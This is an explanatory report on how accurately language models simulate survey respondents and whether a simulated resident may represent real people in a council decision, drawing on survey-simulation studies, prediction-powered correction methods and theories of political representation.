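*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) supports this explanation. Personas built from data on unrelated subjects rarely did better than a prompt with a single demographic attribute, partly because the method got some people's demographics wrong. The council would learn more by asking residents for ten minutes about how they travel and shop than by asking them for two hours about their personalities.

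The models differ too, since Claude Opus 5.5 is much newer than any in the Columbia study and nobody has run it on that study's 164 outcomes. But Park and colleagues found only a small gain from demographics even with the newer model, which suggests that a better model doesn't make up for missing information.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier version of the interview study reported a much higher correlation because it compared each person with their simulation across many questions. For example, nearly everyone wants working street lights and hardly anyone wants a landfill site next door, so a simulation that gave all residents the same typical answers would correlate well with each resident, even though it would show nothing about how they differ.

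### From better individuals to a better population

Relevant personal data can also improve a simulated distribution. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, mainly to study attitudes to retirement. Most of the researchers work for the insurer AXA. They gave a small open model, Qwen3 14B, either seven demographic facts about a person or roughly 175 of the person's answers on health, work, money and family.

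On average across 15 questions, 42% of people would have to change their answer for the simulated distribution to match the real one. With the longer profiles, that share fell to 28%. The longer profiles helped with 12 questions, including general health and attitudes to financial risk, but not with sadness, changes in memory or satisfaction with life.

One question was how likely people were to be working full-time after age 63. Many real respondents gave answers near 0 or near 100. The demographic simulations mostly gave answers near the middle, while the answers from those with longer profiles formed two groups that were closer to the real ones.

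The researchers also trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, on other people's answers to this question. It predicted individuals' answers better than the best simulations did, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.28. But its overall distribution of answers was much less accurate: 60% of people would have to change their answer for it to match the real one, against 33% for the simulations. A council choosing between these methods would need to know whether it wanted to identify the people likely to retire late or estimate how many there are.

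Longer profiles helped less with reproducing people's ignorance. One question asked how much €2,000 would grow to after two years at 10% interest. The simulations based on demographics almost always gave the correct answer, €2,420. Those with longer profiles made some of the mistakes people make, such as forgetting the interest on the first year's interest, but far less often than people do.

Garzón and colleagues also simulated an older American study of why people save for retirement, this time giving the model an average of 465 answers per person. They calculated the same kind of within-group correlation as for schools earlier, but grouped people by age group and gender. On questions about saving, the correlation was 0.17 with demographics alone and 0.06 with the longer profiles, so the simulated answers depended less on age and gender.

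The older study found that financial knowledge, tolerance of risk and thinking about the future affect saving in combination. Only the simulations with longer profiles reproduced a combined effect of all three. But they also produced a link between two of the factors that was absent from the real data, and reversed the direction of another. A researcher without the human results could not have told which patterns were real.

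Simulating people one by one isn't always the best use of a model, even with interviews. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer products and also interviewed them. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, the researchers asked a model to estimate the overall distribution of answers without any information about the participants. When they instead had it simulate all 996 people using demographic personas, the error tripled.

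Adding the interview transcripts restored about half of the missing variety, but the single estimate was still more accurate. Asking each persona for probabilities instead of one answer reduced the error by 35% to 48%, but no method matched a second sample of real people. Research Live reports that one of the worst methods for reproducing the distribution of answers was among the best at picking the most popular one. Prolific's business depends on demand for human participants, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that models are better at describing a split in opinion than at simulating it.

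*What Would GPT Click* (2026) found the same in tests of where people first click on a screen. In 96% of the tasks, simulating participants separately gave a worse distribution than one prompt about the whole population. The simulated individuals chose an average of only 1.16 different options per task, so in most tasks they all clicked in the same place.

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares Pew's twins with high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly overall and were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate differences between groups and portrayed some answers as nearly universal. So moving from generic personas to twins did not eliminate over-determination or flattening.

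Twins can also make groups too similar. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the survey company's test system pulled the answers of Democrats, Republicans and independents towards an even split. It was wrong by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but by 6.6 points overall. Shrinking every gap between groups by a fixed amount would improve twins like Pew's but make these worse, so choosing the right correction requires fresh answers from real people.

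Verasight's simulated people came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval, but were off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Raising their number from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has reason to welcome these results. Still, a question about the closure of a high street is much more like the less prominent questions than the one about presidential approval.

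### Taking one person's place in a group decision

A digital representative needs a different test from a twin that answers surveys, because its words matter only through their effect on a decision. Jarrett and colleagues built representatives that criticise a draft consensus statement on a person's behalf, using data from 2,290 people in 1,662 discussions. They trained two language models on the criticisms that 1,828 of these people had written, then tested the models on the other 462, who had discussed different questions.

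For example, one participant supported a wealth tax but worried that rich people would leave the country if it was too severe. Given the person's original opinion, the larger model wrote a criticism that raised the same worry. The smaller model wrote that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances of the issue, so as a representative it would have left out the one change the person wanted.

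Comparing texts isn't enough to judge a representative, because small differences may grow over several rounds of discussion. Jarrett and colleagues therefore rely on the payoff-based error introduced earlier. It compares how well the outcome suits participants when they act for themselves and when models act for them, and takes the largest gap across the procedures considered. Even when trained models replaced everyone's criticisms, the estimated payoffs fell little or not at all, while untrained models caused a significant loss.

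The outcome also depends on the mediator, the model that turns the criticisms into a revised statement. Suppose five residents discuss a draft statement in favour of closing the high street. Four are happy with it, but the fifth, who has impaired vision, objects that her bus will stop too far away. Her payoff is 0.9 if the revised statement keeps the bus stop and 0.3 if it doesn't. Her digital representative writes only that it agrees with the draft.

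| Mediator | Her payoff if she objects | Her payoff with the representative | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on a lone objection | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Ignores a lone objection | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The representative left out her only objection, but with the second mediator it still gets a perfect score and looks adequate, because that mediator would have ignored her anyway.

Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. Jarrett and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen participant at a time with a language model, and had another model compare the resulting statements with the originals. Even the small untrained model came within 13% of the best possible result. When models replaced the whole group, the gap grew to 30%. The researchers attributed the small difference from single replacements to the mediator, which they had observed disregarding outlying criticisms.

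Some failures were still detectable despite the mediator, since the estimated payoffs fell significantly when an untrained model replaced a single person. But the test is weakest for participants whose objections nobody else shares, and they are also the people a simulation is most likely to get wrong if it draws on what similar people usually say.

The definition partly solves this problem because it uses the largest gap over all the procedures considered, so adding a mediator that acts on lone objections would expose the bad representative. The experiment used only one mediator, so its score measures the representative and that mediator together. The council would have to repeat the test if it changed the procedure.

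An average can also hide a large loss to one person. The experiment reported the average difference in payoffs among the people replaced. If models replaced all five residents, and the woman with impaired vision lost 0.6 while the others lost nothing, the average loss would be 0.12. The council would need to look at each resident's loss separately and ask the residents what they thought of the final statement. Jarrett and colleagues write that human endorsement is the most solid test of a representative.

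## When a simulated group is accurate enough to use

None of the simulations described so far was accurate in every respect, but a council may not need one that is. The accuracy it needs depends on how it will use the answers and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

### Which errors matter for which use

Suppose the council has three plans for the high street, with real support of 55%, 45% and 30%, and its simulation estimates 70%, 60% and 45%. Every estimate is 15 points too high, but the order is right. The council could use the simulation to decide which plan to develop first, but not to tell whether the second plan has a majority, because the simulation shows 60% support for a plan that only 45% of residents back.

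| Use | Errors that do little harm | Errors that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting questions | Wrong percentages | Missing a confusing phrase or an absent answer option |
| Ranking options | The same error for every option | Errors that favour one option over another |
| Estimating a topline | Errors in different groups that cancel out | A lean that most groups share |
| Estimating a small subgroup | Errors about everyone else | Any error about that group, including how much its members disagree |

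Drafting is the least demanding use, because a person reads the output and decides what to do with it. If a simulated shopkeeper objects that the question doesn't explain whether delivery vans count as traffic, the council has found a real fault, even if actual shopkeepers think very differently. For a topline figure, the acceptable error also depends on how close the result is. A six-point error doesn't change the decision if three-quarters of the town support a plan, but it can reverse it if 52% do.

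### Ranking questions before anyone has answered them

Most tests of simulated respondents use questions that people have already answered, so the results may be in the model's training data. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* ruled this out by registering its predictions on 8 July 2026, before the survey used to check them began in the city of Baltimore and neighbouring Baltimore County. For each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a demographic profile and the person's answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions new to the 2026 survey, which 1,161 residents later completed.

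The researchers wanted to know whether a simulation could help choose which questions to include, so they checked whether it ranked the questions correctly. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. They also compared two random halves of the real residents to see how stable each ranking was among real people.

| Questions ranked by | Simulation and residents | Two halves of the residents |
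|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The simulation ranked the average answers well enough to be useful. Two simple statistical predictions from the 2025 data reached correlations of only about 0.2. The ideology result is weaker evidence against the simulation than it seems, because conservatives and liberals differed so little on these mostly local questions that even the two halves of the real sample produced different rankings. The employment result is a little uncertain because it depends on a later fix to a coding error that had discarded some valid simulated answers. Without the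 fix, the correlation is 0.43, which is below the threshold the researchers had set.

The simulation clearly failed to predict variance, so it couldn't reliably identify the questions that everyone answers alike, which pollsters want to drop. About 85% of simulated residents walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% of real ones, and no simulated resident ever cycled. Training the model on about 100 people's earlier answers raised the correlation for variance to 0.44, which passed the threshold but is still weak.

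The racial differences need more care. The simulation ranked the questions fairly well by how Black and White residents would differ, but some of its individual predictions were badly wrong. Black residents were more likely than White residents to have opened a window in the past 24 hours, by roughly 28 percentage points, but the simulation showed almost no difference. It also predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for less time, when they kept them open slightly longer. The researchers suggest that access to air conditioning may be involved. On worry about being able to afford to stay, the simulated gap between the two groups was 0.62 standard deviations and the real one was 0.08. When the researchers ranked the questions by the size of the racial gap and ignored its direction, the correlation between the simulated and real results was −0.05.

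A council could therefore use such a simulation to choose questions for a pilot, but not to report how much two groups differ. It should also be wary of answers that depend on a particular street or housing market, such as how many neighbours people know by name, because those questions produced the largest errors. The simulated residents were also far too well informed. Only 4% of them knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real residents.

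### Fourteen Senate races

An election is a good test of a topline because the result arrives soon after the prediction. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a test on 14 competitive US Senate races. Verasight, which sells surveys of human respondents, fixed its forecasts five weeks before the election, so it could not adjust them afterwards.

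For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 personas in proportions that matched the 2024 election result and Pew's national figures for party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then gave the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. The researchers compared both these forecasts and the polling averages from the same day with preliminary returns.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
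|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors. An error of 8 points in the margin means an error of about 4 points in each party's share. Much of the simulation's disadvantage came from its stronger lean. Subtracting each method's average lean leaves errors of about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls.

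Fourteen races are too few to establish how much worse the simulation is, and predicting one extra winner correctly could easily be luck. The simulation's personas depended on Pew's surveys of real people, so it was not really an alternative to polling. It also had an advantage the council wouldn't have, because a person's party usually predicts their vote.

The breakdown by group was less accurate. Compared with a large CNN survey of voters, the simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups right but understated their size. It did worst with young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose party and past votes reveal the least about their choices.

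Verasight found an average error of 14.5 points in an earlier test on 52 mostly non-political questions. Another Verasight test, which used the older GPT-4o-mini, included a question about relaxing local zoning rules to build more homes. That is much closer to the council's problem than a Senate race. The simulation put the wrong option in the lead and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

### Training a model on survey results

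One way to improve a simulation is to train it on how groups have answered other surveys. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, did this with 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and the answers of 22 groups. For each group and question, they adjusted the model to bring its probabilities for the answer options closer to the real shares. The quantity they minimised was

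Σ *h* · log(*h*/*m*), summed over the answer options,

where *h* is the share of the group that chose an option and *m* is the model's probability for it. This becomes large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose, so the training directly penalises a model for leaving out a minority.

Training brought the models' answers closer to those of real people on OpinionQA questions about subjects that were not in the training data. On a distance measure where 0 is a perfect match, the best untrained version of Llama-3-70B scored 0.138 and the trained version scored 0.094. A model that spread its answers evenly would score 0.178, and a second sample of real people would score about 0.031. Training therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and a second human sample. The models also improved on questions from the General Social Survey,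 which a different organisation runs.

The gains were even across groups, and Suh and colleagues think this is because every group contributed the same number of examples. For a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, training closed 38% to 54% of the gap to a second human sample for each of the 22 groups. It helped about as much with age groups not in the training data. They don't know whether the method works for people who combine several identities, or how well it would follow changing opinions. They estimate that 25 times as much data would bring one model's distance down to 0.07, still more than twice that of a second human sample.

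These are averages over hundreds of questions, and the council has only one question. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, trained models on the same dataset and tested them on two newer Pew questions. On a question about whether Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of their decisions, the models' average answer was off by about 1.2 points on a four-point scale. On one about living standards, it was off by about 1.4 points on a six-point scale. Prompts that only listed a person's traits did about as well. So training on surveys can make a model more accurate in general and still leave it badly wrong on a particular question.

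### Correcting a simulation with a random sample

If the council can ask even a small random sample of residents, it can measure the simulation's error on its own question and subtract it. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. The basic formula is

corrected estimate = simulated average for the whole town + average of (real answer − simulated answer) in the human sample.

Suppose the council simulates all 3,000 residents and gets 62% support for closing the street. It then asks 100 randomly chosen residents and compares each person's real answer with the simulated one.

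| | Simulated as supporting | Simulated as opposing |
|---|---|---|
| Really supports | 35 | 10 |
| Really opposes | 25 | 30 |

Of the 100, 45 actually support the closure, but 60 do in the simulation. The simulation overstates support by 15 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 15 = 47%.

Without the simulation, the council would have reported 45%. The formula adds two points, the difference between simulated support in the town (62%) and in the sample (60%). This corrects for the sample having, by chance, slightly too few of the kinds of people the model predicts will support the plan.

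On average, the correction removes the model's bias, however large, because the human sample measures it. But it makes the estimate more precise than the human sample alone only if the differences between real and simulated answers vary less from person to person than the real answers do. Here they vary more (a variance of 0.33 against 0.25), because the simulation is wrong about 35 of the 100 people. The margin of error is therefore about 11 points, compared with about 10 for the human sample alone.

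Krsteski and colleagues reduce the simulation's influence by multiplying every simulated answer in the formula by a weight between 0 and 1. When the simulated population is large, the best weight is roughly the covariance between the real and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated ones. Here that is 0.08/0.24, or a third. The estimate becomes 45.7% and the margin of error falls to about 9 points, roughly what a survey of 112 residents would give without the simulation.

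Krsteski and colleagues tested this with 100 human answers on the two Pew questions and one about how many calories people eat in a day. Without correction, the four simulation methods were off by an average of 35% to 86% of the true figure. With a well-chosen weight on the simulation, the average error fell to between 3% and about 5%. The best weights were small, averaging between 0.05 and 0.3 for the three questions. At full weight, combining the simulation with the 100 human answers gave an estimate only as precise as 57 to 68 human answers would give alone.

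The gains in precision are usually small too. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) applied the correction to 83 questions from two large American surveys. The best language models increased the effective sample size by just under 3% on average, while ordinary statistical models trained on earlier surveys increased it by 12% for health questions and 7.5% for opinion questions. A 3% gain is equivalent to about 100 extra interviews in a national survey of 3,500 people, but the council, with its sample of 100, could get the same gain by interviewing three more people.

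Language models are more useful when a question is new and there are no earlier answers to train a statistical model on. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini was about as accurate at predicting how people rate their own health as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people's answers.

The human sample has to be random, or at least properly weighted, since the formula can't correct for people who never respond. The council also can't correct the estimate with answers it used to train the model, because the model will look more accurate on those people than it is on everyone else. Krsteski and colleagues had 1,000 human answers to divide, and got the least biased estimates by using 200 for training and 800 for the correction. The correction applies only to the estimate and leaves the simulated residents' individual answers as wrong as before, so a follow-up question needs a new human sample.

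### Why a correct total can leave a group wrong

Suppose the simulation is exactly right about the town's 300 shopkeepers, 20% of whom support the closure, but puts support among everyone else at 75% when it is really 60%. Simulated support for the whole town is 69.5%, and real support is 56%. If the council corrects for this by subtracting 13.5 points from every group, the figure for everyone else becomes 61.5%, close to the real 60%, but the figure for shopkeepers drops to 6.5%. The correction makes the estimate for the most affected group much worse, and the council can't detect this from the town's total, which now matches the real 56%.

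Krsteski and colleagues found a real case of this in the data on calories. Correcting a trained model for the whole population reduced its error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but increased it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Error fell for all five of the other groups they checked, which were defined by race or income. A single correction will often help most groups if the model's errors are mostly in the same direction, but the council can't assume they are.

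The solution is to calculate a separate correction for each group, using a random sample of its members. A random sample of 100 residents would include about 10 shopkeepers, and a sample of 10 has a margin of error of about 31 points. Wei and Zhu warn that corrections become unstable with samples this small. The council would have to interview many more shopkeepers, and by then it might not need the simulation. Simulations are most tempting for small groups that are hard to reach, but it is also hardest to collect enough answers from those groups to correct a simulation.

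### Checks to ask for

A company selling simulated respondents will probably show the council how closely their overall results match a real poll. That comparison is a reasonable start, but it can miss each of the failures described earlier, so the council should ask for five more comparisons with real answers.

| What to compare | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Average answer in each subgroup | Errors that cancel out in the topline |
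| Variance within each subgroup | Flattening, with minority views missing |
| Correlations between answers to different questions | Simulated people whose opinions are too consistent |
| People with uncommon combinations of traits | A model that uses one trait and ignores the other |
| Questions newer than the training data | A model that repeats published results |

Two surveys of real people wouldn't match exactly, so the fairest standard for a simulation is how much two human samples differ. Verasight estimated this by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people from its own survey data. Its simulation came close to that standard on the most familiar partisan questions, but not on several other political questions.

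Uncommon combinations of traits are difficult because a model may have no examples of them. Cao and colleagues' method uses a separate set of adjustable numbers for each trait, so it can handle a new combination by adding the effects of its parts. The mathematical argument for adding them assumes that the traits are unrelated among people who give the same answer. But if most shopkeepers who cycle deliver by cargo bike, nearly all of them might want the cars gone, and the averages for shopkeepers and for cyclists would not show this.

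Testing on new questions matters because a model can look accurate without predicting anything. The Baltimore researchers also simulated six questions that people had already answered in 2025. Every simulated resident with an earlier answer repeated it, and since opinion had hardly changed in a year, the averages were almost perfect. In contrast, the largest error in Verasight's test of digital twins came on a question about how much people had heard about a US operation in Venezuela that took place after the model was trained.

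### Professional guidance and a shared test

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, commissioned *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) from a task force with members from universities, polling organisations and technology companies. The report ranks three uses of simulated respondents by risk. Testing a questionnaire before real people see it is the least risky. Filling in missing answers is riskier, especially for groups with few or no real respondents, and replacing people altogether is the riskiest. The report avoids the term "synthetic sample" because simulating respondents does not involve sampling people.

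They recommend judging a simulation on four criteria. Validity is whether it does the intended task, which includes following the survey's instructions and avoiding impossible answers. Performance is how accurate it is, and sensitivity is how much the results change with a different prompt or model. Reliability is whether it gives consistent results when repeated, which can change when a company updates its model. They set no pass mark, and they warn against assuming that success at one task carries over to another. A model that predicted Senate races well would still need to be tested on shopping behaviour before being used to predict it.

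Anyone who publishes results should at least disclose what they used AI for, how many human respondents took part, and how people checked the output. The number of human respondents would be especially informative in the council's case, because "3,000 simulated residents, based on interviews with 12 people" gives a very different impression from "3,000 responses". Rothschild and colleagues also advise including some real respondents even when simulated ones provide most of the data. Pew Research Center is stricter and uses simulations only for experiments on the method, never to report what the public thinks.

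The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, is trying to make results comparable across models. Its *Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* sets out three things to test: whether a model predicts a group's opinions accurately, whether its predictions improve when it is given new information about the group, and whether it does equally well for different populations. In one example, the model is told that, in a group of young American women in cities, 70% find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable and 40% are neutral about bonds with fictional characters. It must then predict what percentage of the group would choose each answer about bonds with AI chatbots.

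The framework scores one question at a time, so a model could score well and still get the correlations between answers wrong. The pilot uses surveys about the future of AI, although the method would work with other subjects. To apply it to the high street, the council would need residents' real answers to several local questions, some to give the model and others to check its predictions. It would also have to decide what score was good enough, since, as eWEEK points out, institutions have no shared standard for when a model is representative enough.

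## Whether a model may represent people in a decision

Suppose the council finds a model accurate enough to predict, to within a few points, how the town would answer its question. The council could consider that prediction before deciding, as it would a traffic forecast. It could also record in the minutes that it has consulted residents, and count simulated answers wherever its rules require real ones. The model would then take the residents' place in the decision, and accuracy alone may not justify that.

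### The argument for proxies

The case for using a model this way has four premises.

1. People should be heard on decisions that affect them.
2. Most of them can't take part.
3. A model can predict accurately what they would say.
4. An accurate prediction of what people would say is enough to represent them.

Few people dispute that residents should be heard, and researchers can measure how well a model predicts their views. So far, models do passably on familiar questions and large groups, but badly on local questions and small groups. The argument over letting a model represent residents therefore depends on whether they really can't take part and whether accurate prediction is enough.

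Most people would say a council has heard a resident only if she had a chance to speak, somebody had to listen, and she could object if they misunderstood her. If correct information about her opinion were enough, an accurate prediction would count as hearing her by definition, but so would secretly reading her diary. The argument sounds convincing partly because its first premise uses "heard" in the more demanding sense, while its last premise establishes only that the council has the information.

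### Whether people really can't take part

Wide participation can be extremely slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the United States took 20 years to reform its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Public consultations invited everyone affected to contribute, and many rounds of feedback produced a ten-variable formula that doctors and patient groups praised.

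They explain the difficulty with a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin. A decision should count everyone equally, include as many people as possible and rest on careful discussion, but it is hard to achieve all three. If each of the town's 3,000 adults spoke for three minutes, the meeting would last 150 hours. A referendum includes everyone equally but doesn't require discussion. A citizens' assembly, chosen by lot, has equality and discussion but leaves nearly everybody out.

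Three thousand people can't all deliberate together, but they can take part in other ways. The council could post everyone a ballot, phone a random 340 residents or draw 30 by lot and pay them for a weekend. Some people miss a Tuesday evening meeting because they are at work or looking after children, and the council could reach them by offering childcare or a different day.

AI can also make it easier for people to participate without replacing them. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is a mediator like the one in Jarrett and colleagues' experiment. It drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each participant would rank them and holds a simulated election to choose one. Up to this point it works as a proxy. But the participants then criticise the winning statement and vote on revised versions, so they can object if the model has wrongly predicted what they want. Tessler and colleagues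 report that groups endorsed its statements more than statements written by human mediators.

A council with a cheap simulation of its residents has less reason to pay for the hall, childcare or postage needed to consult them. After a few years, it might have stopped providing any practical way for most residents to take part, and could then truthfully report that they have none. The premise that people have no practical way to take part is more convincing when there are too many small decisions to gather people for each one, such as the millions of judgements a chatbot makes about what it should and shouldn't write.

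### What it takes to represent someone

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin examined what people mean by representation. Four of the meanings she discussed are useful here.

| Kind of representation | What it requires | What a model could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | People gave the representative the right to act for them | Whatever right residents choose to give it |
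| Accountability | They can demand an explanation and remove the representative | They could have it switched off, but a person must answer for it |
| Resemblance | The representative is like them in ways that matter | Answers that match theirs, if it is accurate |
| Acting for others | The representative pursues their interests and responds to them | Some of this, if residents can correct it |

Accuracy tests measure only how closely a model resembles the group it speaks for. Pitkin thought that resemblance mattered when the purpose was to inform, as with a map or a portrait, but that it gave little guidance on how a representative should act. People can hold representatives to account for their actions, but hardly for their characteristics.

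The difference appears when the council negotiates. Suppose a councillor offers to let vans in until ten in the morning if the shopkeepers drop their opposition. No survey has covered this offer. A representative has to decide whether it is good enough, whether to ask for eleven, and whether to go back to the shopkeepers first. A model could produce a plausible reply, but predicting that most shopkeepers would accept doesn't give it the right to accept for them.

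Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* draws on Pitkin to explain why proposals for AI and democracy so often favour small panels of randomly chosen citizens. It suggests, as acknowledged speculation, that this kind of democracy appeals both to sincere engineers and to people with more selfish motives. Making a panel resemble the population does look like an engineering problem, because its builders can measure and reduce the differences between the two, but there is no comparable error rate for whether people have authorised the panel to act for them.

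A model can predict people's answers accurately without being authorised to speak for them. In an invented case, the council's model predicts 97% of the 300 shopkeepers' answers correctly, but the shopkeepers vote by 280 to 20 that it may not speak for them. The council can still use the predictions as good information. But it can't count them as the shopkeepers' consent, any more than a man who always knows how his wife will vote can fill in her ballot. The shopkeepers may have sensible reasons for refusing a model they know is accurate, such as wanting to see the delivery plan before revealing their views, or wanting to make councillors face them in person.

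In the other case, the shopkeepers approve a model by 280 to 20. It estimates that 5% of them want a loading bay, when 40% do. The council could say that it dealt with the representative the shopkeepers chose, but their approval means little if they gave it because a salesman told them the model was accurate. Twenty shopkeepers also never approved it. Of the 120 who want the bay, the estimate counts at most 15. Unless shopkeepers can see the estimate the council received, the other 105 may not learn of the mistake until there is nowhere for vans to stop.

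Neither model is an adequate representative. The shopkeepers need a way to inspect, correct and dismiss either model, and the council has to respect their decision.

People sometimes represent others who never appointed them. A court may appoint a guardian, for instance, but the guardian answers to the court and is needed because the person can't make decisions alone. That reason doesn't apply to a local shopkeeper, who can make decisions and whom the council could easily visit and ask.

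The council officer who chooses the model and writes its prompts also has a conflict of interest, because the officer works for the body that proposed the closure. This becomes a problem when the council treats the model's output as the residents' side of the argument, much as if one party in a lawsuit had picked the other party's lawyer. An elected council can still consult a model for advice without residents' permission, just as it can hire a traffic engineer.

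### Speaking for others without their experience

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff describes a similar problem among people. Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Indigenous women. Indigenous writers asked Cameron to "move over", and Cameron agreed. Their complaint was that the books were disempowering for Indigenous authors, and making the books more accurate wouldn't have addressed it.

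Alcoff doesn't conclude that people should speak only for themselves, because refusing to speak for others may leave an injustice unchallenged, and silence also has effects. Alcoff asks would-be speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their position affects what they say, whether they will answer for it, and what their words are likely to do. A model can't take responsibility for any of this, so the council has to answer these questions, including why it prefers simulating a shopkeeper to phoning one. If it prefers the simulation because real shopkeepers are slow and argumentative, it has a reason to phone them.

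In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge conditionally defended representation by people who share a group's experience. Mansbridge thought that such representation had drawbacks, including the risk of treating a group as if it had an essential nature. But the benefits could outweigh them in four circumstances: when a group distrusts outsiders, when its interests on an issue are not yet politically well defined, when others have long regarded its members as unfit to govern, and when past discrimination has made a government seem less legitimate to them.

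One of Mansbridge's examples is Carol Moseley-Braun, who in 1993 was the only Black member of the US Senate. That year the Senate was considering whether to renew a design patent for an emblem that included the Confederate flag, an issue that had played no part in any election campaign. Moseley-Braun noticed what the emblem meant, objected, and persuaded the Senate to refuse the renewal.

A model probably can't take over this role. It can combine things that people have written, and might well predict that some Black Americans would object to a Confederate flag. But someone has to think to prompt it, and a council won't ask about a problem it hasn't noticed. Residents who distrust the council are also unlikely to confide in its software. Simulating a shopkeeper doesn't show that shopkeepers can govern, or make the council more legitimate to people it has ignored. Mansbridge also wanted a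 group to have several representatives because its members disagree, but a model that flattens those disagreements may give much the same view even if it is run 300 times.

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, a review of proposals to replace human participants in research and AI development with language models. The proposals mostly aimed to cut costs and make data more diverse. They argue that replacing participants conflicts with representation, inclusion and understanding, the values that work with participants is supposed to serve. A company can generate answers from simulated people of every background without including anyone from those backgrounds. Real participants can also refuse to answer or tell the researcher that a question is bad.

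### Predicting votes without replacing voters

Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, rejected replacing participants with models, even though they had evidence that models could predict people very well. Some of them run Polis, an online platform for public discussion, and others work for Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Their position bears on a possible objection from supporters of proxies, that the theories above are old and models now predict people better than the theorists could have imagined.

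On Polis, participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. The software groups people who vote alike and searches for statements that all the groups support. In 2018, about 2,000 of the 65,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used it to discuss how to improve their area. That is about 3% of residents, compared with the 0.1% to 0.3% that Small and colleagues give as typical for such an exercise.

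Large discussions can have thousands of statements, and most people vote on fewer than 100, so more than 90% of the possible votes may be missing. The researchers gave a language model a participant's earlier votes and asked whether that person would agree with another statement. The model had no feedback training, yet its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated: when it gave a 90% chance of agreement, people agreed about 90% of the time. Most of its predictions had at least 90% confidence.

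Calibration is an average, though, so it can be perfect overall while the model fails a minority. Suppose the model makes 1,000 predictions, each with 90% confidence. For 900 of them, about people with familiar sets of opinions, it is right 95% of the time. For the other 100, about people whose opinions don't fit a type, it is right 45% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. That makes 855 plus 45 correct predictions, or exactly 90%.

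Small and colleagues warn of this risk for groups whose views don't fit stereotypical ideologies. In Bowling Green, one opinion group was more progressive and the other more conservative. A resident who wanted both legal protection for gay people and harsher sentences for drug users would have agreed with each group on one question. A model given only the resident's vote for legal protection might well predict the wrong vote on sentencing.

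The test also covered only people who had taken part. The other 63,000 residents had left no votes for the model to use, and they may differ from people who vote on statements about traffic. The good calibration is evidence that the model can fill gaps in a participant's record, but little evidence that it can create records for everyone else.

Then the researchers had Claude vote on the statements as itself. Its votes differed from those of both groups but were significantly closer to the progressive group's. Claude also passed less often than the progressive group did, even though it has no experience of living in Bowling Green. The comparison involves only one town and a model from 2023, but it shows why a platform that used such a model to moderate or summarise the discussion would need to check whether the model favoured one side.

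Small and colleagues reject replacing participants on both ethical and performance grounds. They say it would be catastrophic for large-scale deliberation if developers replaced whole groups with "simulacrums designed by a very different population". People who discuss an issue also learn to understand each other, gain confidence and discover who among them would make a good leader. A simulation would lose these benefits even if it predicted every vote correctly. It could also destroy people's trust in public discussions, since nobody could be sure the other side was human.

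The researchers do accept prediction as a way to give participants more influence. For example, the software could show people the statements on which their votes are hardest to predict, so that the few minutes they give provide more information. It could also publish the real votes next to the estimated totals, with error margins. They also suggest including only confident predictions, but then people who are hard to predict would drop out of the estimates. It would be better to ask those people more questions.

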